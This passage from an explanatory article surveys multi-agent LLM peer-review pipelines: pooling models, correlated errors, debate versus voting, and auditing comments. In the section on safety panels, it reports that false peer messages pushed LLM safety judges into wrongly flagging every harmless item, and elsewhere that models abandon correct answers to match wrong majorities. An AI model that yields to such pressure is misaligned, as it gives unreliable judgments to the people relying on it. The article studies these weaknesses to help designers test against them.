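Part of the gain may come from writing more comments. On a separate set of conference papers, OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 averaged 19 comments per paper, while a single prompt to DeepSeek averaged 3.7. Nguyen and colleagues consider the larger number of comments the main advantage of such systems. They also ran all the models without extended reasoning, and a single prompt with extended reasoning might have closed some of the gap.

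### Why 'coarse fell below a single prompt

The system coarse is closer than OpenAIReview to what most people mean by a multi-agent reviewer. One agent assesses the whole paper, others each read a section, and further agents try to refute the proofs in mathematical parts. An editing step then removes duplicates and filters the comments. With all four models that Nguyen and colleagues tried, coarse found fewer errors than the same model with a single prompt. Reviewer3, a commercial system, found 26.5% of the errors, also below most of the single-prompt results.

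Nguyen and colleagues attribute both results to the systems' purpose. Each system reports only its five to ten most important comments, so it leaves out many smaller errors that its agents may have detected. An editor might prefer such a review even though it scores badly on this test.

The short comment list is a plausible but probably incomplete explanation for why 'coarse found less. On the conference papers, 'coarse averaged 6.4 comments with its best model, more than the 3.7 from the single prompt to DeepSeek. The section agents may also have lacked context from elsewhere in the paper, or the filter may have removed the wrong comments. Nguyen and colleagues scored each system as a whole, so we can't tell from their results which step lost the errors.

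### Pooling six models

The six models found different errors when they all ran inside OpenAIReview. Together they caught 83.3%, or 11.7 points more than GPT-5.5 alone, with a 95% confidence interval for the gain of 8.1 to 15.1 points. If their misses had been independent, the share of errors that all six missed would have been the product of their individual miss rates:

0.284 × 0.319 × 0.442 × 0.474 × 0.546 × 0.670 = 0.007

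If the six models had missed errors independently, the pool would have caught about 99.3% of them. But all six models missed the same 16.7%, about 24 times the predicted share. The other five models caught 41% of the errors that GPT-5.5 missed, whereas independent models with the same detection rates would have caught about 98%.

Some of these shared misses may be due to problems with the test itself. When Nguyen and colleagues checked 40 of the planted errors by hand, they judged 33 valid, five ambiguous and two not errors. A perfect score was therefore probably out of reach, but the sample is too small to show how much of the 16.7% is due to invalid or ambiguous errors.

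The models also differed in how much they added to the pool. Nguyen and colleagues counted the paragraphs that drew comments from GPT-5.5, from Claude Opus 4.7 and from the four cheaper models as a group. An average of 9.4 paragraphs per paper drew comments from all three. GPT-5.5 alone commented on another 6.4, the cheaper models alone on 4.2, and Claude alone on only 0.7. Claude had the second-best detection rate but added almost no paragraphs to those the others had commented on. Two models can comment on the same paragraph for different reasons, so this count may understate Claude's contribution. Still, it is a good reason to choose panel members by what they add to the existing panel rather than by their individual scores.

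Zubeldia and colleagues found a similar partial overlap between reviewers in the astrophysics papers they studied. Reviewers with similar detection rates caught visibly different errors, and agreement between pairs ranged from 0.2 to 0.54. The reviewers agreed more about which papers were difficult than about which errors to report. Within a paper, whether a system found one error did little to predict whether it would find another.

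Pooled LLM reviews still miss many of the concerns that human reviewers raise. Mueller (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, compared panels of up to eight models from different families with the human reviews of 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences. Together, the models missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that humans raised. Nguyen and colleagues examined 70 conference papers and found that humans raised roughly nine concerns per paper about scope, novelty or motivation that none of the three AI systems flagged. Human reviewers wrote 39% of all comments but 80% of those about the paper as a whole.

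Human reviewers can be mistaken, so missing one of their complaints is not always a failure. But planted-error tests contain few problems like a lack of originality, which can't be introduced by editing a sentence. The 83.3% figure is therefore weak evidence of how much of a full human review a pool could replace.

For scores, Mueller found that eight models were worth only 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and that their errors were two to four times as correlated as humans' errors. Mueller then tried six remedies, including a more varied set of models and prompts that highlighted missed weaknesses. None of them both made the judgments independent again and improved the panel's scores. In *Position: Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI reviews at ICLR 2026 and also found that AI reviewers agreed too much, both about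 a single paper and from one paper to the next.

### A hundred errors in ten psychology papers

Pooling brought a larger gain in Litvak's test. Litvak drew the errors from a list of 62 types in experimental psychology. The models found nearly all of the first set, so Litvak made the errors harder to find, partly by deleting text. Litvak removed a statistical transformation that one paper's meta-analysis required and, from another paper, the sentence explaining how the main measure was calculated.

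The weakest system, Reviewer3, caught 30 of the 100 errors. All the general-purpose models together caught 91, and adding the two commercial tools, Refine.ink and Reviewer3, raised the total to 93. The comment counts and costs below are sums over the systems on Litvak's leaderboard, including duplicate comments.

| Reviewers | Errors caught | Comments per paper | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
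| GPT-5.5 alone | 71 | 51 | $0.30 |
| General-purpose models, pooled | 91 | 321 | about $1.90 |
| All systems, pooled | 93 | 364 | more than $50 |

An author could thus catch 20 more errors across the ten papers for about $16 in total. Catching the last two errors costs about $500, nearly all of it for Refine.ink. Litvak notes that Refine.ink adds more than any other system when the pool contains only GPT-5.5, although several cheaper models score higher on their own. Once the pool includes all the general-purpose models, however, Refine.ink adds hardly anything.

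Nine independent reviewers with the detection rates on the leaderboard would together have missed about 0.05% of the errors, but the nine general-purpose models together missed 9%. Several of these models were closely related, such as GPT-5.5 with and without high reasoning effort.

In one of the seven omissions that every system missed, Litvak had removed a paper's preregistration details and its authors' statement that they had reported all measures and exclusions. Preregistration is the practice of publishing a study plan before collecting data. A careful reviewer would ask about both missing items, since without them the authors might have tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked. Litvak points to an earlier benchmark, AbsenceBench, in which models struggled to identify deleted passages even when given both versions of a document.

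Adding more models with the same instructions is unlikely to solve this, but giving a model a different role might. For example, an agent with a checklist of what a psychology paper should disclose can look for each item in turn, so it doesn't have to notice unprompted that something is missing.

Litvak used a model to identify which comments matched the planted errors, and only spot-checked its output. Litvak also did not measure false positives, so we don't know how many of the 321 comments per paper are worth reading.

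### Does a second run of the same model help?

Litvak's reruns found no additional errors, though Litvak did not vary the settings that control how random a model's answers are. Teo and colleagues instead built their test on the assumption that more reviews would find more errors. Their system, Multi-Layered Review, wrote four reviews of each altered paper, and they counted an error as found if any of the four mentioned it. Under this rule, another review can raise the detection rate but never lower it. They also measured groups of one to six reviews.

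The full system has three agents. One summarises the appendix so that the main reviewer does not complain that details given there are missing. An optional second agent searches the web for related work. The main agent goes over the paper three times, writing first an outline, then detailed notes on the evidence and possible weaknesses, and finally the review.

Teo and colleagues planted 1,164 contradictions in 257 papers from five AI conferences. To grade their severity, they had a model map each paper's claims, evidence and methods as a network. Contradictions closer to a main claim counted as more serious. The system caught about four times as many of the contradictions in main claims as the next best system with its original model, and it caught a smaller share of the less central ones. Even a single review caught substantially more than the rival systems.

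Multi-Layered Review had a smaller lead on the withdrawn papers. It found 26% of the errors by the lenient standard and 16% by the strict one, compared with 18% and 9% for the best competing system.

Neither result is evidence for dividing work among agents, because Teo and colleagues used only the main agent in both tests. The three passes may not be necessary either, because a variant that combined them into one prompt performed comparably at about a third of the cost.

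Review length may explain why repetition could help this system but not the models in Litvak's test. The main agent's outline, notes and review total about 2,900 tokens, so the review can list only a limited number of weaknesses. An agent that notices fifteen problems but has room for six may report a different six next time. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 wrote about 51 comments per paper, so it had probably already reported most of what it noticed. If this is right, asking for a longer list would often be cheaper than asking for another review. This is a guess, because the two studies also differed in models, fields and types of error.

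The money spent on running one reviewer several times could instead pay for different reviewers. Four reviews by Teo and colleagues' main agent cost about $1.64 per paper, not much less than the $1.90 for all nine general-purpose entries on Litvak's leaderboard.

### Repeated scores

Scores also vary from run to run. Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland measured this variation in *Can We Believe AI Peer Review?* (2026). According to Voss's *56.5% Score Drift* (2026), the team had models review 200 papers from ICLR 2025 and 2026 ten times each under identical conditions, which produced nearly 14,000 reviews. The steadiest model, GPT-6-Sol, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of the papers. GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna did so for just over 30%.

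Ten identical scores in a row is a demanding standard, though Voss treats missing it as a failure at a reviewer's most basic task. A model that gave each paper its usual score 94.5% of the time would give ten identical scores to only about 57% of papers. The differences were also small, with all ten scores within one point of each other for 91.5% to 100% of papers, depending on the model. Human reviewers agree with one another far less. Across 36,464 submissions to ICLR 2027, Guo found a correlation of only 0.20 between one reviewer's rating and the average of the other two.

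Averaging a few runs removes some of this noise. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, score 230 papers several times from their abstracts. The correlation between its scores and the papers' actual standing rose from 0.396 with one run to 0.460 when two were averaged, and a third run added nothing. The averaged scores were just as lenient as the single ones. With a fixed pass mark of 6, the model's decisions were barely better than chance whether it used one, two or three runs.

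Guo's results show that a model's bias can be much larger than its noise. Rerunning Claude Opus 4.6 moved only one paper across the acceptance threshold, as did rerunning Opus 5.5. Switching from Opus 4.6 to 5.5 moved 15 of 22 papers from acceptance to rejection and none the other way. The two versions still ranked a larger set of 57 papers fairly similarly, with a correlation of 0.73. A conference that averages ten runs of one model would therefore get steady scores, but they could shift substantially when the provider updates the model.

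When a panel mixes model families, its average score also depends heavily on how many lenient models it includes. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Flash gave 150 papers an average rating of 8.08, close to "accept", while Anthropic's Haiku gave the same papers 3.95, a borderline rejection. Converting each model's scores to ranks before averaging would remove that dependence, but not the mistakes the models share.

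A model can also be highly consistent because it gives almost every paper the same verdict. *Into the Unknown* (2026) used models to grade AI agents' attempts at open research problems. GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade in all four runs for 86.5% of the submissions, compared with 57.7% for Claude Opus 5.5. But Astra let no submission past the second of the successive requirements, so some of its consistency came from failing every submission. Claude was slightly more consistent than Astra on the individual items of the marking scheme.

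### The price of pooling

Someone has to read all the false alarms that a pool collects. Nguyen and colleagues got some idea of this burden from the public version of OpenAIReview, which used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 1,360 reviews of 1,100 papers over thirteen weeks. The reviews contained 27,587 comments, or about 20 each. Users voted on only 690 of the comments, liking 407 and disliking 283.

A language model then sorted the disliked comments by the likely reason, and the researchers checked a sample of its labels.

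| Likely reason for the dislike | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | 109 | 38.5% |
| Correct, but the author dismissed it | 63 | 22.3% |
| Trivial nitpick | 49 | 17.3% |
| Unreasonable demand for detail | 43 | 15.2% |
| Error in converting the file to text | 18 | 6.4% |
| Unclear | 1 | 0.4% |

About 16% of the comments that received a vote were false positives. The share could be quite different among the 97% of comments that received no vote, since people may vote mainly when a comment delights or annoys them. Users also marked 1,348 comments as resolved, but they did this more often for comments they disliked (41%) than for those they liked (24%), so many were probably using the button to dismiss comments.

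Nitpicks and unreasonable demands together were nearly as common as false positives. Checking whether comments are true would not remove them, because a nitpick can be true. Guo found a similar pattern in longer reviews. After a rewrite into a standard format, reviews by Claude Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. Another model checked the weaknesses against the text of 30 papers. It rated 83% of Opus 5.5's points as supported by the paper and only 5% as contradicted by it, compared with 87% and 8% for Opus 4.6. The checker may make some of the same mistakes as the reviewers, but most of the extra points appear to be real observations. This doesn't show that they were worth an author's time. In Teo and colleagues' user study, researchers who had uploaded their own manuscripts agreed with only 68% of the weaknesses they rated.

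Pooling comments from several models gives authors more to check. On Nguyen and colleagues' conference papers, the six models in OpenAIReview together wrote an average of about 77 comments per paper, compared with 19 from GPT-5.5 alone. Merging duplicates would shorten the list, but every comment that only one model made would remain. If an author needs five minutes to check each comment, GPT-5.5's list would take about an hour and a half and the unmerged pool more than six hours.

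An author who asked for an AI review can skim it and stop at any point. Heng Li (2026) points out in *Is AI review better than human review?* that normal journal rules require authors to answer every comment. Li has seen an AI produce more than 30 bullet points on a single paper and finds it painful to imagine authors answering each one. AAAI avoided this burden at its 2026 conference by not requiring authors to reply to its AI reviews point by point.

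## Letting reviewers discuss and reach a decision

A pool of 77 comments is more than most authors want to read, and a conference needs one verdict rather than six. Many pipelines therefore let the agents read one another's reports and revise their own before a final vote or summary, as human committees do. But language models often change a correct answer because several peers disagree, even when the peers give no reasons.

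### How a debate runs

Suppose agents A, B and C review the hospital paper. A notices that the abstract gives an accuracy of 87% and the results table 78%. B and C miss this, but both complain that the paper tests no rival forecasting method, although it does so in an appendix. A debate would take them through these steps:

1. Each agent reads the paper and writes a first report alone.
2. The pipeline copies each report into the other agents' next prompts.
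3. Each agent revises its report. B and C can check the table and add the mismatch. A can point to the appendix, but B and C won't see that until the next round.
4. The agents repeat the exchange until a stopping rule ends it. Most designs fix the number of rounds at two or three, though a pipeline could also stop when a round changes nothing.
5. The agents vote on each comment or on the whole paper, or a meta-reviewer reads the final reports and decides.

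Yilun Du and colleagues proposed an early version of discussion between agents in 2023, in which each agent answered a question, read all the other answers and revised its own. In later "sparse" versions, each agent reads only some of the other answers. In "centralized" versions, a single agent collects the answers and writes the next draft.

Discussion takes more computation than a vote. Five agents that vote on their first reports make five model calls. Two rounds of revision bring the total to 15, and each of the ten extra calls processes the other reports as well as the paper.

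Another arrangement has two agents argue before a judge. A skeptic claims that the hospital paper tests no rival method, an advocate for the authors quotes the appendix, and a third agent decides whether the claim stands. Open discussion among peers tends to end in agreement because every agent may change its position. Here the advocate must disagree, so the two sides have no reason to converge. But the advocate will also attack the skeptic's true claims, so the judge has to be good enough to recognize a bad defence.

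### Can a correct minority persuade the others?

The best argument for discussion is that voting doesn't take evidence into account. In Donghwan Kim's trios, the two weaker models outvoted the best model when it was right more often than they corrected it when it was wrong. If the best model could show the others why it was right, some of those votes might change. This should work well for errors that are hard to notice but easy to confirm, like the mismatch between 87% and 78%, and less well for judgments about originality, which no agent can settle by looking at a table.

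But an agent may also move towards the majority simply because it is the majority. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) measured how often models adopted a wrong answer from a group of seven peers, and how this changed when some of those peers ("allies") gave the right answer instead. With no allies, small models (up to 4 billion parameters) adopted the wrong answer 27.8% of the time, and large ones (27 billion or more) 7.1% of the time. One ally did not help the small models (29.2%). Their rate dropped only as the allies approached a majority, reaching 3.5% with four. The large models' rate fell with each added ally, reaching 1.3% with three. A lone correct reviewer is therefore more likely to sway strong models than the cheap ones that designers often use to fill a panel.

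*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) found that peers who agreed with each other were more effective at misleading models that had been right than at correcting models that had been wrong. In *One Axis, No Brake* (2026), groups that unanimously gave a wrong answer caused about 2.2 times as many harmful revisions as groups with mixed answers.

These results imply that correlated errors do more damage in a debate than in a panel. When the other agents share a misconception, the one agent that got the point right is most likely to change its answer, because the rest of the group unanimously disagrees with it. In a panel, its correct comment would at least remain among the pooled comments.

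### Why the average belief may not change

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, argue mathematically that discussion alone should not make agents more accurate. In their model, each agent has a weight for every possible answer. The probability that an agent gives an answer is that answer's share of the agent's total weight, and the paper calls this probability the agent's belief. After reading a set of answers, the agent adds 1 to an answer's weight for each time it appears in the set.

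Suppose five identical agents each start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on the wrong one, so each is right with probability 3/5, or 60%. Each agent then reads all five answers, including its own. If c of them are right, its new belief in the right answer is

(3 + c) / (5 + 5)

| Right answers among the five | Chance of this happening | New belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 30% |
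| 1 | 7.7% | 40% |
| 2 | 23.0% | 50% |
| 3 | 34.6% | 60% |
| 4 | 25.9% | 70% |
| 5 | 7.8% | 80% |

On average, three of the five answers are right, so the average new belief is (3 + 3)/10, which is still 60%. Lucky groups become more confident in the right answer and unlucky ones in the wrong answer, and the two effects cancel. A quantity whose expected next value equals its current value, such as a gambler's money in a fair game, is called a martingale.

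Discussion can even make the final vote slightly less accurate. Before any discussion, a majority of these five agents is right 68.3% of the time. After one round, that falls to 66.7%, averaged over the six rows of the table. All five agents have by then read the same answers and hold the same new belief, so they are more likely to be right or wrong together.

Choi and colleagues compared debate with voting on seven benchmarks covering arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, logic, common sense and human preferences. Five copies of a small model either voted on their first answers or debated and then voted. These are the average accuracies:

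| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Open debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Open debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Centralized debate, two rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |

Voting was more accurate than debate with both models, and longer debates did worse than shorter ones. The largest loss was on arithmetic, where the Qwen agents scored 99% by voting but 76% after two rounds of open debate. The average accuracy of the individual agents, measured before the vote, stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the theorem predicts.

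Debate did better on some questions. When Choi and colleagues gave the agents different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, two rounds of open debate scored 84.2% on professional medicine, and a vote scored 82.4%. But with a different set of roles on school mathematics, the vote scored 93.7% and debate 80.3%. With a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, voting and the best debates scored almost the same.

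The theorem depends on assumptions that a paper review may not satisfy. The most important is that agents count answers and ignore the reasons behind them. If correct comments come with better evidence and the agents recognize it, the average should rise. If wrong answers are more persuasive, as *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* found, it should fall. To estimate how much favoring correct answers could help, Choi and colleagues used the answer key to stop agents from abandoning a correct answer. After five rounds, the Qwen agents reached 82.9%, compared with 76.9% from voting. A real pipeline has no answer key, so they also tried using the majority's answer as a guide. The best version of this reached 76.3%, slightly below a plain vote.

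The basic theorem also assumes that an agent's peers are, on average, as likely to be right as the agent itself. In a mixed panel, a weak agent should improve by copying stronger ones, while a strong agent should get worse by copying weaker ones. Choi and colleagues extend the result to a measure of the whole group's belief, which also has no tendency to rise. This gives a designer little reason to expect that discussion will make the panel better than its best member.

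A debate over a review also doesn't have to end in one answer. An agent that reads another agent's comment can add it to its own list of errors without dropping any, and the theorem doesn't describe that kind of exchange well. Choi and colleagues tested one open-ended task, summarizing news articles, and found almost no change in quality from round to round. But in that task each new summary replaces the last one, while reviewers can keep adding to a list of errors.

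### One false assertion before a vote

Discussion can also turn a useful panel into a harmful one. In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (Hu and Qu, 2026), six open models from five families judged whether content was unsafe. Each model judged an item alone, then again after a message in which six simulated peers asserted the wrong label. In a control condition, the peers abstained. The panel flagged an item when at least four models voted to flag it.

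| Harmless items wrongly flagged | Average model | Panel vote |
|---|---|---|
| Judging alone | 36.4% | 21.6% |
| After peers who abstained | 56.5% | 43.0% |
| After peers who gave the wrong label | 87.5% | 100% |

In the first two conditions, the panel beat its average member. After the false message, it did worse and wrongly flagged every harmless item in all six datasets. For example, all six models called the question "What's the best way to gut a fish?" safe when they judged alone and unsafe after the message.

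Condorcet's theorem explains the reversal. The average model was wrong 87.5% of the time, and at that error rate a majority vote is more likely to be wrong than a single model. If six independent models each had that error rate, at least four of them would be wrong about 97% of the time. Some of the actual models were wrong more often than average, which raised the panel's predicted error rate to 100%. The shared message had already made nearly all of the models wrong, so the panel could fail without correlated errors within each condition.

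Peers also swayed the models without being unanimous. In a test with four of the models, one wrong peer increased the flip rate for correct "safe" verdicts by about 12 percentage points, and six wrong peers brought it to 96%. Warning one model afterwards to think independently restored only 44% of the verdicts that the message had changed.

When peers contradicted a model's verdict, the model also switched far more often if they said "unsafe" (75.3% of the time) than if they said "safe" (16.8%). If paper reviewers behave similarly, a false complaint will spread more easily than a correct defence of the paper. However, Hu and Qu did not test paper review, and the peers in their experiments gave verdicts without evidence. Most of the models were also small and old. Newer proprietary models varied widely. GPT-4.1-mini changed 8% to 20% of its correct verdicts on harmless items, depending on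 the dataset, and the more recent GPT-5.4-mini changed 12% to 58%, so a designer can't assume that a newer model will resist false accusations.

### RoundtableReview: six roles and a weighted vote

*Discuss More, Comment Less* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents RoundtableReview, which is close to the open debate described above. Its six agents all run on GLM-5.2. Three have academic roles and three have industry roles, and each searches its own outside source, such as survey papers, patents or code repositories. The agents first review the paper separately and write at most three comments each. If the paper's authors already admit a limitation, the agents are not allowed to present it as a new weakness.

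Each agent then marks every comment by the others as one it agrees with, one that needs improvement or one it disagrees with. The system drops a comment if at least three of the other five agents oppose it. The agent that wrote a surviving comment can keep, revise or withdraw it. Finally the other agents vote for or against it, and a separate chair turns the approved comments into three to six recommendations.

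Zhou and colleagues gave the agents' votes different weights, which they chose by tuning. On a research paper, the "academic expert" has a weight of 1.8 and the "industry manager" 0.9. When the "cross-domain researcher" writes a comment, the academic expert and the "strategic leader" have a combined weight of 3.15 against 3.09 for the other three, so two agents can outvote three. All six run on the same model, so their titles reflect different instructions and sources, not a record of better judgment. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* advises against this kind of weighting unless past performance supports it, because labels of authority make models more likely to accept wrong answers as well as right ones.

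To test RoundtableReview, Zhou and colleagues had two AI writing programs draft 40 papers and revise them in response to a review. Three judge models then compared the drafts with the revisions. For papers written by ARIS, one of the two programs, the judges preferred the revision in 92.5% to 97.5% of cases when the review came from RoundtableReview, 75% to 90% when it came from GLM-5.2 alone, and 50% to 90% when it came from the reviewer in AI Scientist-v2. Human judges also favoured RoundtableReview, and Zhou and colleagues found that both the discussion and the weighted voting contributed to its results.

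RoundtableReview's advantage over a single model was not consistent. Claude Fable 5 compared ARIS papers revised with RoundtableReview against versions revised with GLM-5.2 alone, and each version won 42.5% of the comparisons. Claude preferred the RoundtableReview version for clarity (57.5% to 7.5%) and the single-model version for scientific depth (47.5% to 25%).

This experiment measures whether a review helps a program improve a draft, not whether the comments are correct or how many errors the agents found. A short list of agreed recommendations may simply be easier for the program to follow. The voting rule is also a poor fit for finding errors, since a comment on a mistake that only one agent can recognize is unlikely to win the vote.

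### Tree-of-Concerns: a skeptic against an advocate

*Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) uses debate to find limitations that authors have not admitted. Five skeptics work separately, one each on scope, methods, theory, reproducibility and fairness. Each skeptic makes a claim and quotes evidence from the paper. An advocate answers for the authors, and the skeptic must then revise or withdraw the claim. If a moderator decides that the claim suggests a more specific problem, the process repeats once for that problem. Finally, a single LLM call assesses each surviving claim from all five perspectives and keeps, relabels, downgrades or rejects it.

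The researchers tested the system on 414 papers with 1,905 listed limitations, about half from reviewers' comments and half from criticisms in later papers. Coverage in the table is the share of these limitations found in a system's top ten claims. An LLM judge measured both figures.

| System | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt to one model | 18.6% | 14.4% |
| One skeptic, reasoning step by step | 32.6% | 22.5% |
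| Tree-of-Concerns without the final panel step | 34.0% | 34.6% |
| Full Tree-of-Concerns | 36.1% | 40.3% |

Compared with one skeptic, the full system raised precision by 79% in relative terms but coverage by only 11%. Its main benefit was fewer bad claims, since it found only slightly more of the real limitations. This is the expected effect of an advocate, which can rebut claims but isn't tasked with finding missed problems. A single careful prompt provided most of the coverage, probably with a small fraction of the compute.

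The results don't show how much of the gain came from the debate. The main comparison includes versions without the branches, the follow-up claims and the final panel, but none without the advocate. The final panel, which involves no debate, accounts for 5.7 of the 17.8 points of added precision. Checking each comment separately might achieve much of the rest.

### Eight models through a whole conference review

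*Second Opinions or Echoes?*, by Mueller, Yuxiang Wei and others, is the most complete test of discussion among LLM reviewers. It covered 1,404 conference submissions and compared the models with the recorded decisions of human reviewers and area chairs at four stages: the first reviews, the authors' rebuttal, the discussion and the area chair's decision. The eight models came from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok, Qwen, GLM and Kimi families, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026), a news account of the study.

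At the first stage, individual models' scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as well as other humans' scores did, and Kimi K3 had the strongest agreement. But the models' errors were so correlated that all eight together were worth only 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. Since one model is worth about one person on this measure, adding the other seven helps roughly as much as adding one or two people would.

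Rebuttal and discussion did not correct the errors the models shared at the start. After reading one another's reviews, the models gave more similar ratings, but the new ratings matched human assessments no better than the old ones. Jin and colleagues had seen a similar narrowing of scores in their 2024 simulation, but they had no comparison with real decisions on this scale.

This convergence can mislead whoever makes the decision. An area chair who sees scores of 3, 5 and 8 knows that something about the paper needs attention. If discussion moves all three scores to 6 without anyone learning anything new about the paper, the chair loses that warning.

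A meta-reviewer can't easily recover information that the first reviews left out. At the last stage of the study, the researchers had nine models act as area chairs. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read the original human reviews. For one paper that the conference had rejected, all nine recommended acceptance after reading the AI reviews, but most recommended rejection after reading the human ones.

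Part of that gap is unsurprising, because the real area chairs based their decisions on the human reviews, and a model that reads the same reviews has an advantage in predicting those decisions. The 11.2% figure measures how often AI chairs unanimously disagreed with the actual decision, and in some of those cases the AI chairs' decision may have been better.

Discouraging conformity was one of the six remedies that fell short. One likely reason is that an instruction to disagree can change what an agent writes without giving it new information about the paper. An agent that shares its peers' blind spot may respond to the instruction by making a different mistake.

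The study measures the models against human judgment, which may itself be wrong. The pooled reviews missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that humans raised, but that figure doesn't account for valid concerns that only the models raised. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that AI reviews beat unusually good reviews by well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. If that holds more widely, some of what Mueller and colleagues counted as shared error may be cases where the models were right and the humans were wrong. But better reviews don't necessarily come with more accurate scores, and Mueller and colleagues' result is still a strong reason not to treat agreement after discussion as evidence that the agents are right.

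### Ranking papers instead of debating scores

A conference that accepts a fixed share of its submissions needs to know which papers are stronger, not what score each one deserves. It can get this from pairwise ranking, in which a model reads two papers at a time and picks the better one. A standard way to turn the results into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each paper a strength s and assumes that

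probability that paper i beats paper j = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

A paper with strength 3 should beat a paper with strength 1 in three out of four comparisons. A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the recorded results.

Pairwise ranking largely removes the problem of some models being more lenient than others, because a lenient model is lenient to both papers it compares. This problem is serious when a conference uses scores, as the gap between Guo's two versions of Claude Opus showed. Pairwise ranking also doesn't require the models to see one another's opinions, so each comparison can stay separate.

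Comparing every pair of papers is impractical for a large conference. The 23,000 papers that AAAI reviewed for 2026 would make about 264 million pairs. If each paper appeared in ten comparisons, there would be 115,000 comparisons in total. The organisers should present each pair in both orders, since a model may favour whichever paper comes first.

Pairwise ranking doesn't remove preferences that all the models share. If every model prefers polished writing, the ranking will consistently reward it. A ranking also doesn't show whether a paper is sound, because one paper comes first even when every paper in the batch has a fatal error. A journal editor with a single manuscript would find a list of its errors more useful than a ranking.

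### When to allow discussion

For scores and verdicts, a designer should start by combining separate reviews without discussion. This takes less compute, and discussion did not reliably improve the results in either Choi and colleagues' benchmarks or the study of 1,404 submissions. If a pipeline includes discussion, its designers should save the first reports and compare a vote based on them with the final result. This takes little extra work because the pipeline produces those reports anyway.

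Discussion is more likely to help when agents have different evidence. For example, one agent may have run the hospital paper's code while another has read the study that the introduction misrepresents. The pipeline should pass on the code's output or the relevant passage along with each agent's conclusion, so that the other agents can check the conclusion. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* similarly recommends treating a peer's answer as a claim to check against the input rather than as a vote.

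For error reports, the agents can argue about individual comments, as in Tree-of-Concerns, but a majority shouldn't be able to delete a comment just because the other agents missed the problem. A rebuttal should have to quote the passage that answers the complaint. The pipeline can also hide how many agents support each comment and what titles they hold, since both can sway a model but don't affect whether the comment is true.

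Sharing information with only some of the reviewers is sometimes better. *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* considers journals that give human reviewers an AI assessment of a manuscript. If both reviewers read it, they may repeat its mistakes and investigate the same issues. If only one reads it, the journal can benefit from the AI's help and still get an independent reading. The same reasoning applies to a panel of agents, where one could see the earlier reports and the rest could work from the paper alone.

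Hu and Qu recommend testing each model both alone and with the shared messages it will receive in use. For a paper-review pipeline, a designer could insert a false but plausible complaint into one agent's first report and count how many other agents adopt it. The designer could also tell one agent about a real error that the others have missed and count how often the final report includes it.

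## Auditing each comment before it reaches the author

An audit step checks each comment from a panel or discussion against the paper, regardless of how many agents agree with the comment. The step only removes or corrects comments, so it can't raise a pipeline's detection rate. It is meant to make a long pooled report accurate enough to be worth reading.

### One comment through the audit

Suppose a reviewer of the hospital paper writes: "The authors test their model on a single year of admissions and compare it with no other forecasting method, so the accuracy claim is unconvincing." An auditor, usually another LLM call, could handle the comment in five steps:

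1. It splits the comment into claims that the paper can confirm or contradict. Here there are two, one about the single year and one about the missing comparison.
2. It finds the passages that bear on each claim. The data section gives the test period, and an appendix compares the model with a rival method.
3. It looks for text that already answers the comment. The appendix answers the complaint about the comparison, but nothing answers the one about the single year.
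4. It judges validity and severity. The surviving claim is true and fairly serious, because one year may not include an unusual winter.
5. It keeps, corrects or drops the comment. Here it deletes the false half and keeps the rest. If the reviewer had complained only about the comparison, the auditor would have dropped the whole comment.

Finding the right passage is often difficult because reviewers seldom say where to look. *ReGround* (2026) linked reviewers' comments to the parts of the paper that authors cited in reply. The comment itself pointed to the same part in only about 18% of these pairs. Some comments also can't be settled from the paper alone. If a reviewer calls the forecasting method outdated, for example, the auditor needs to search the literature. Guo gave the model that checked weaknesses a separate label for such comments.

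Splitting the comment helps because many comments mix true and false claims. For *ReviewScore* (Ryu, Jang and colleagues, 2025), 15 graduate students checked human reviews of 40 ICLR submissions. They found that 15.2% of the weaknesses rested on something false and that the submissions already answered 26.4% of the questions. Eight LLMs then attempted the same judgments and agreed with the students more when they rated each premise separately than when they rated a whole weakness. Even then, agreement was only moderate (0.3 to 0.4, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

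### What a filter gains and loses

If a pooled report has 30 comments, 18 true and 12 false, an audit that removes 70% of the false comments and 10% of the true ones deletes an average of 8.4 false comments and 1.8 true ones. Precision rises from 60% (18/30) to 82% (16.2/19.8). At five minutes per comment, the author saves about 50 minutes.

The author also never learns of nearly two real problems, because about one in six of the deleted comments was correct. If one of those problems was the wrong sign in the hospital paper's equation, the author would have been better off reading all 30 comments.

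A second auditor can make the filter more cautious or more aggressive. The last two rows of this table assume that both auditors have the same error rates and err independently.

| Rule | True comments left | False comments left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 18 | 12 | 60% |
| One auditor | 16.2 | 3.6 | 82% |
| Drop only if both auditors reject | 17.8 | 6.1 | 74% |
| Drop if either auditor rejects | 14.6 | 1.1 | 93% |

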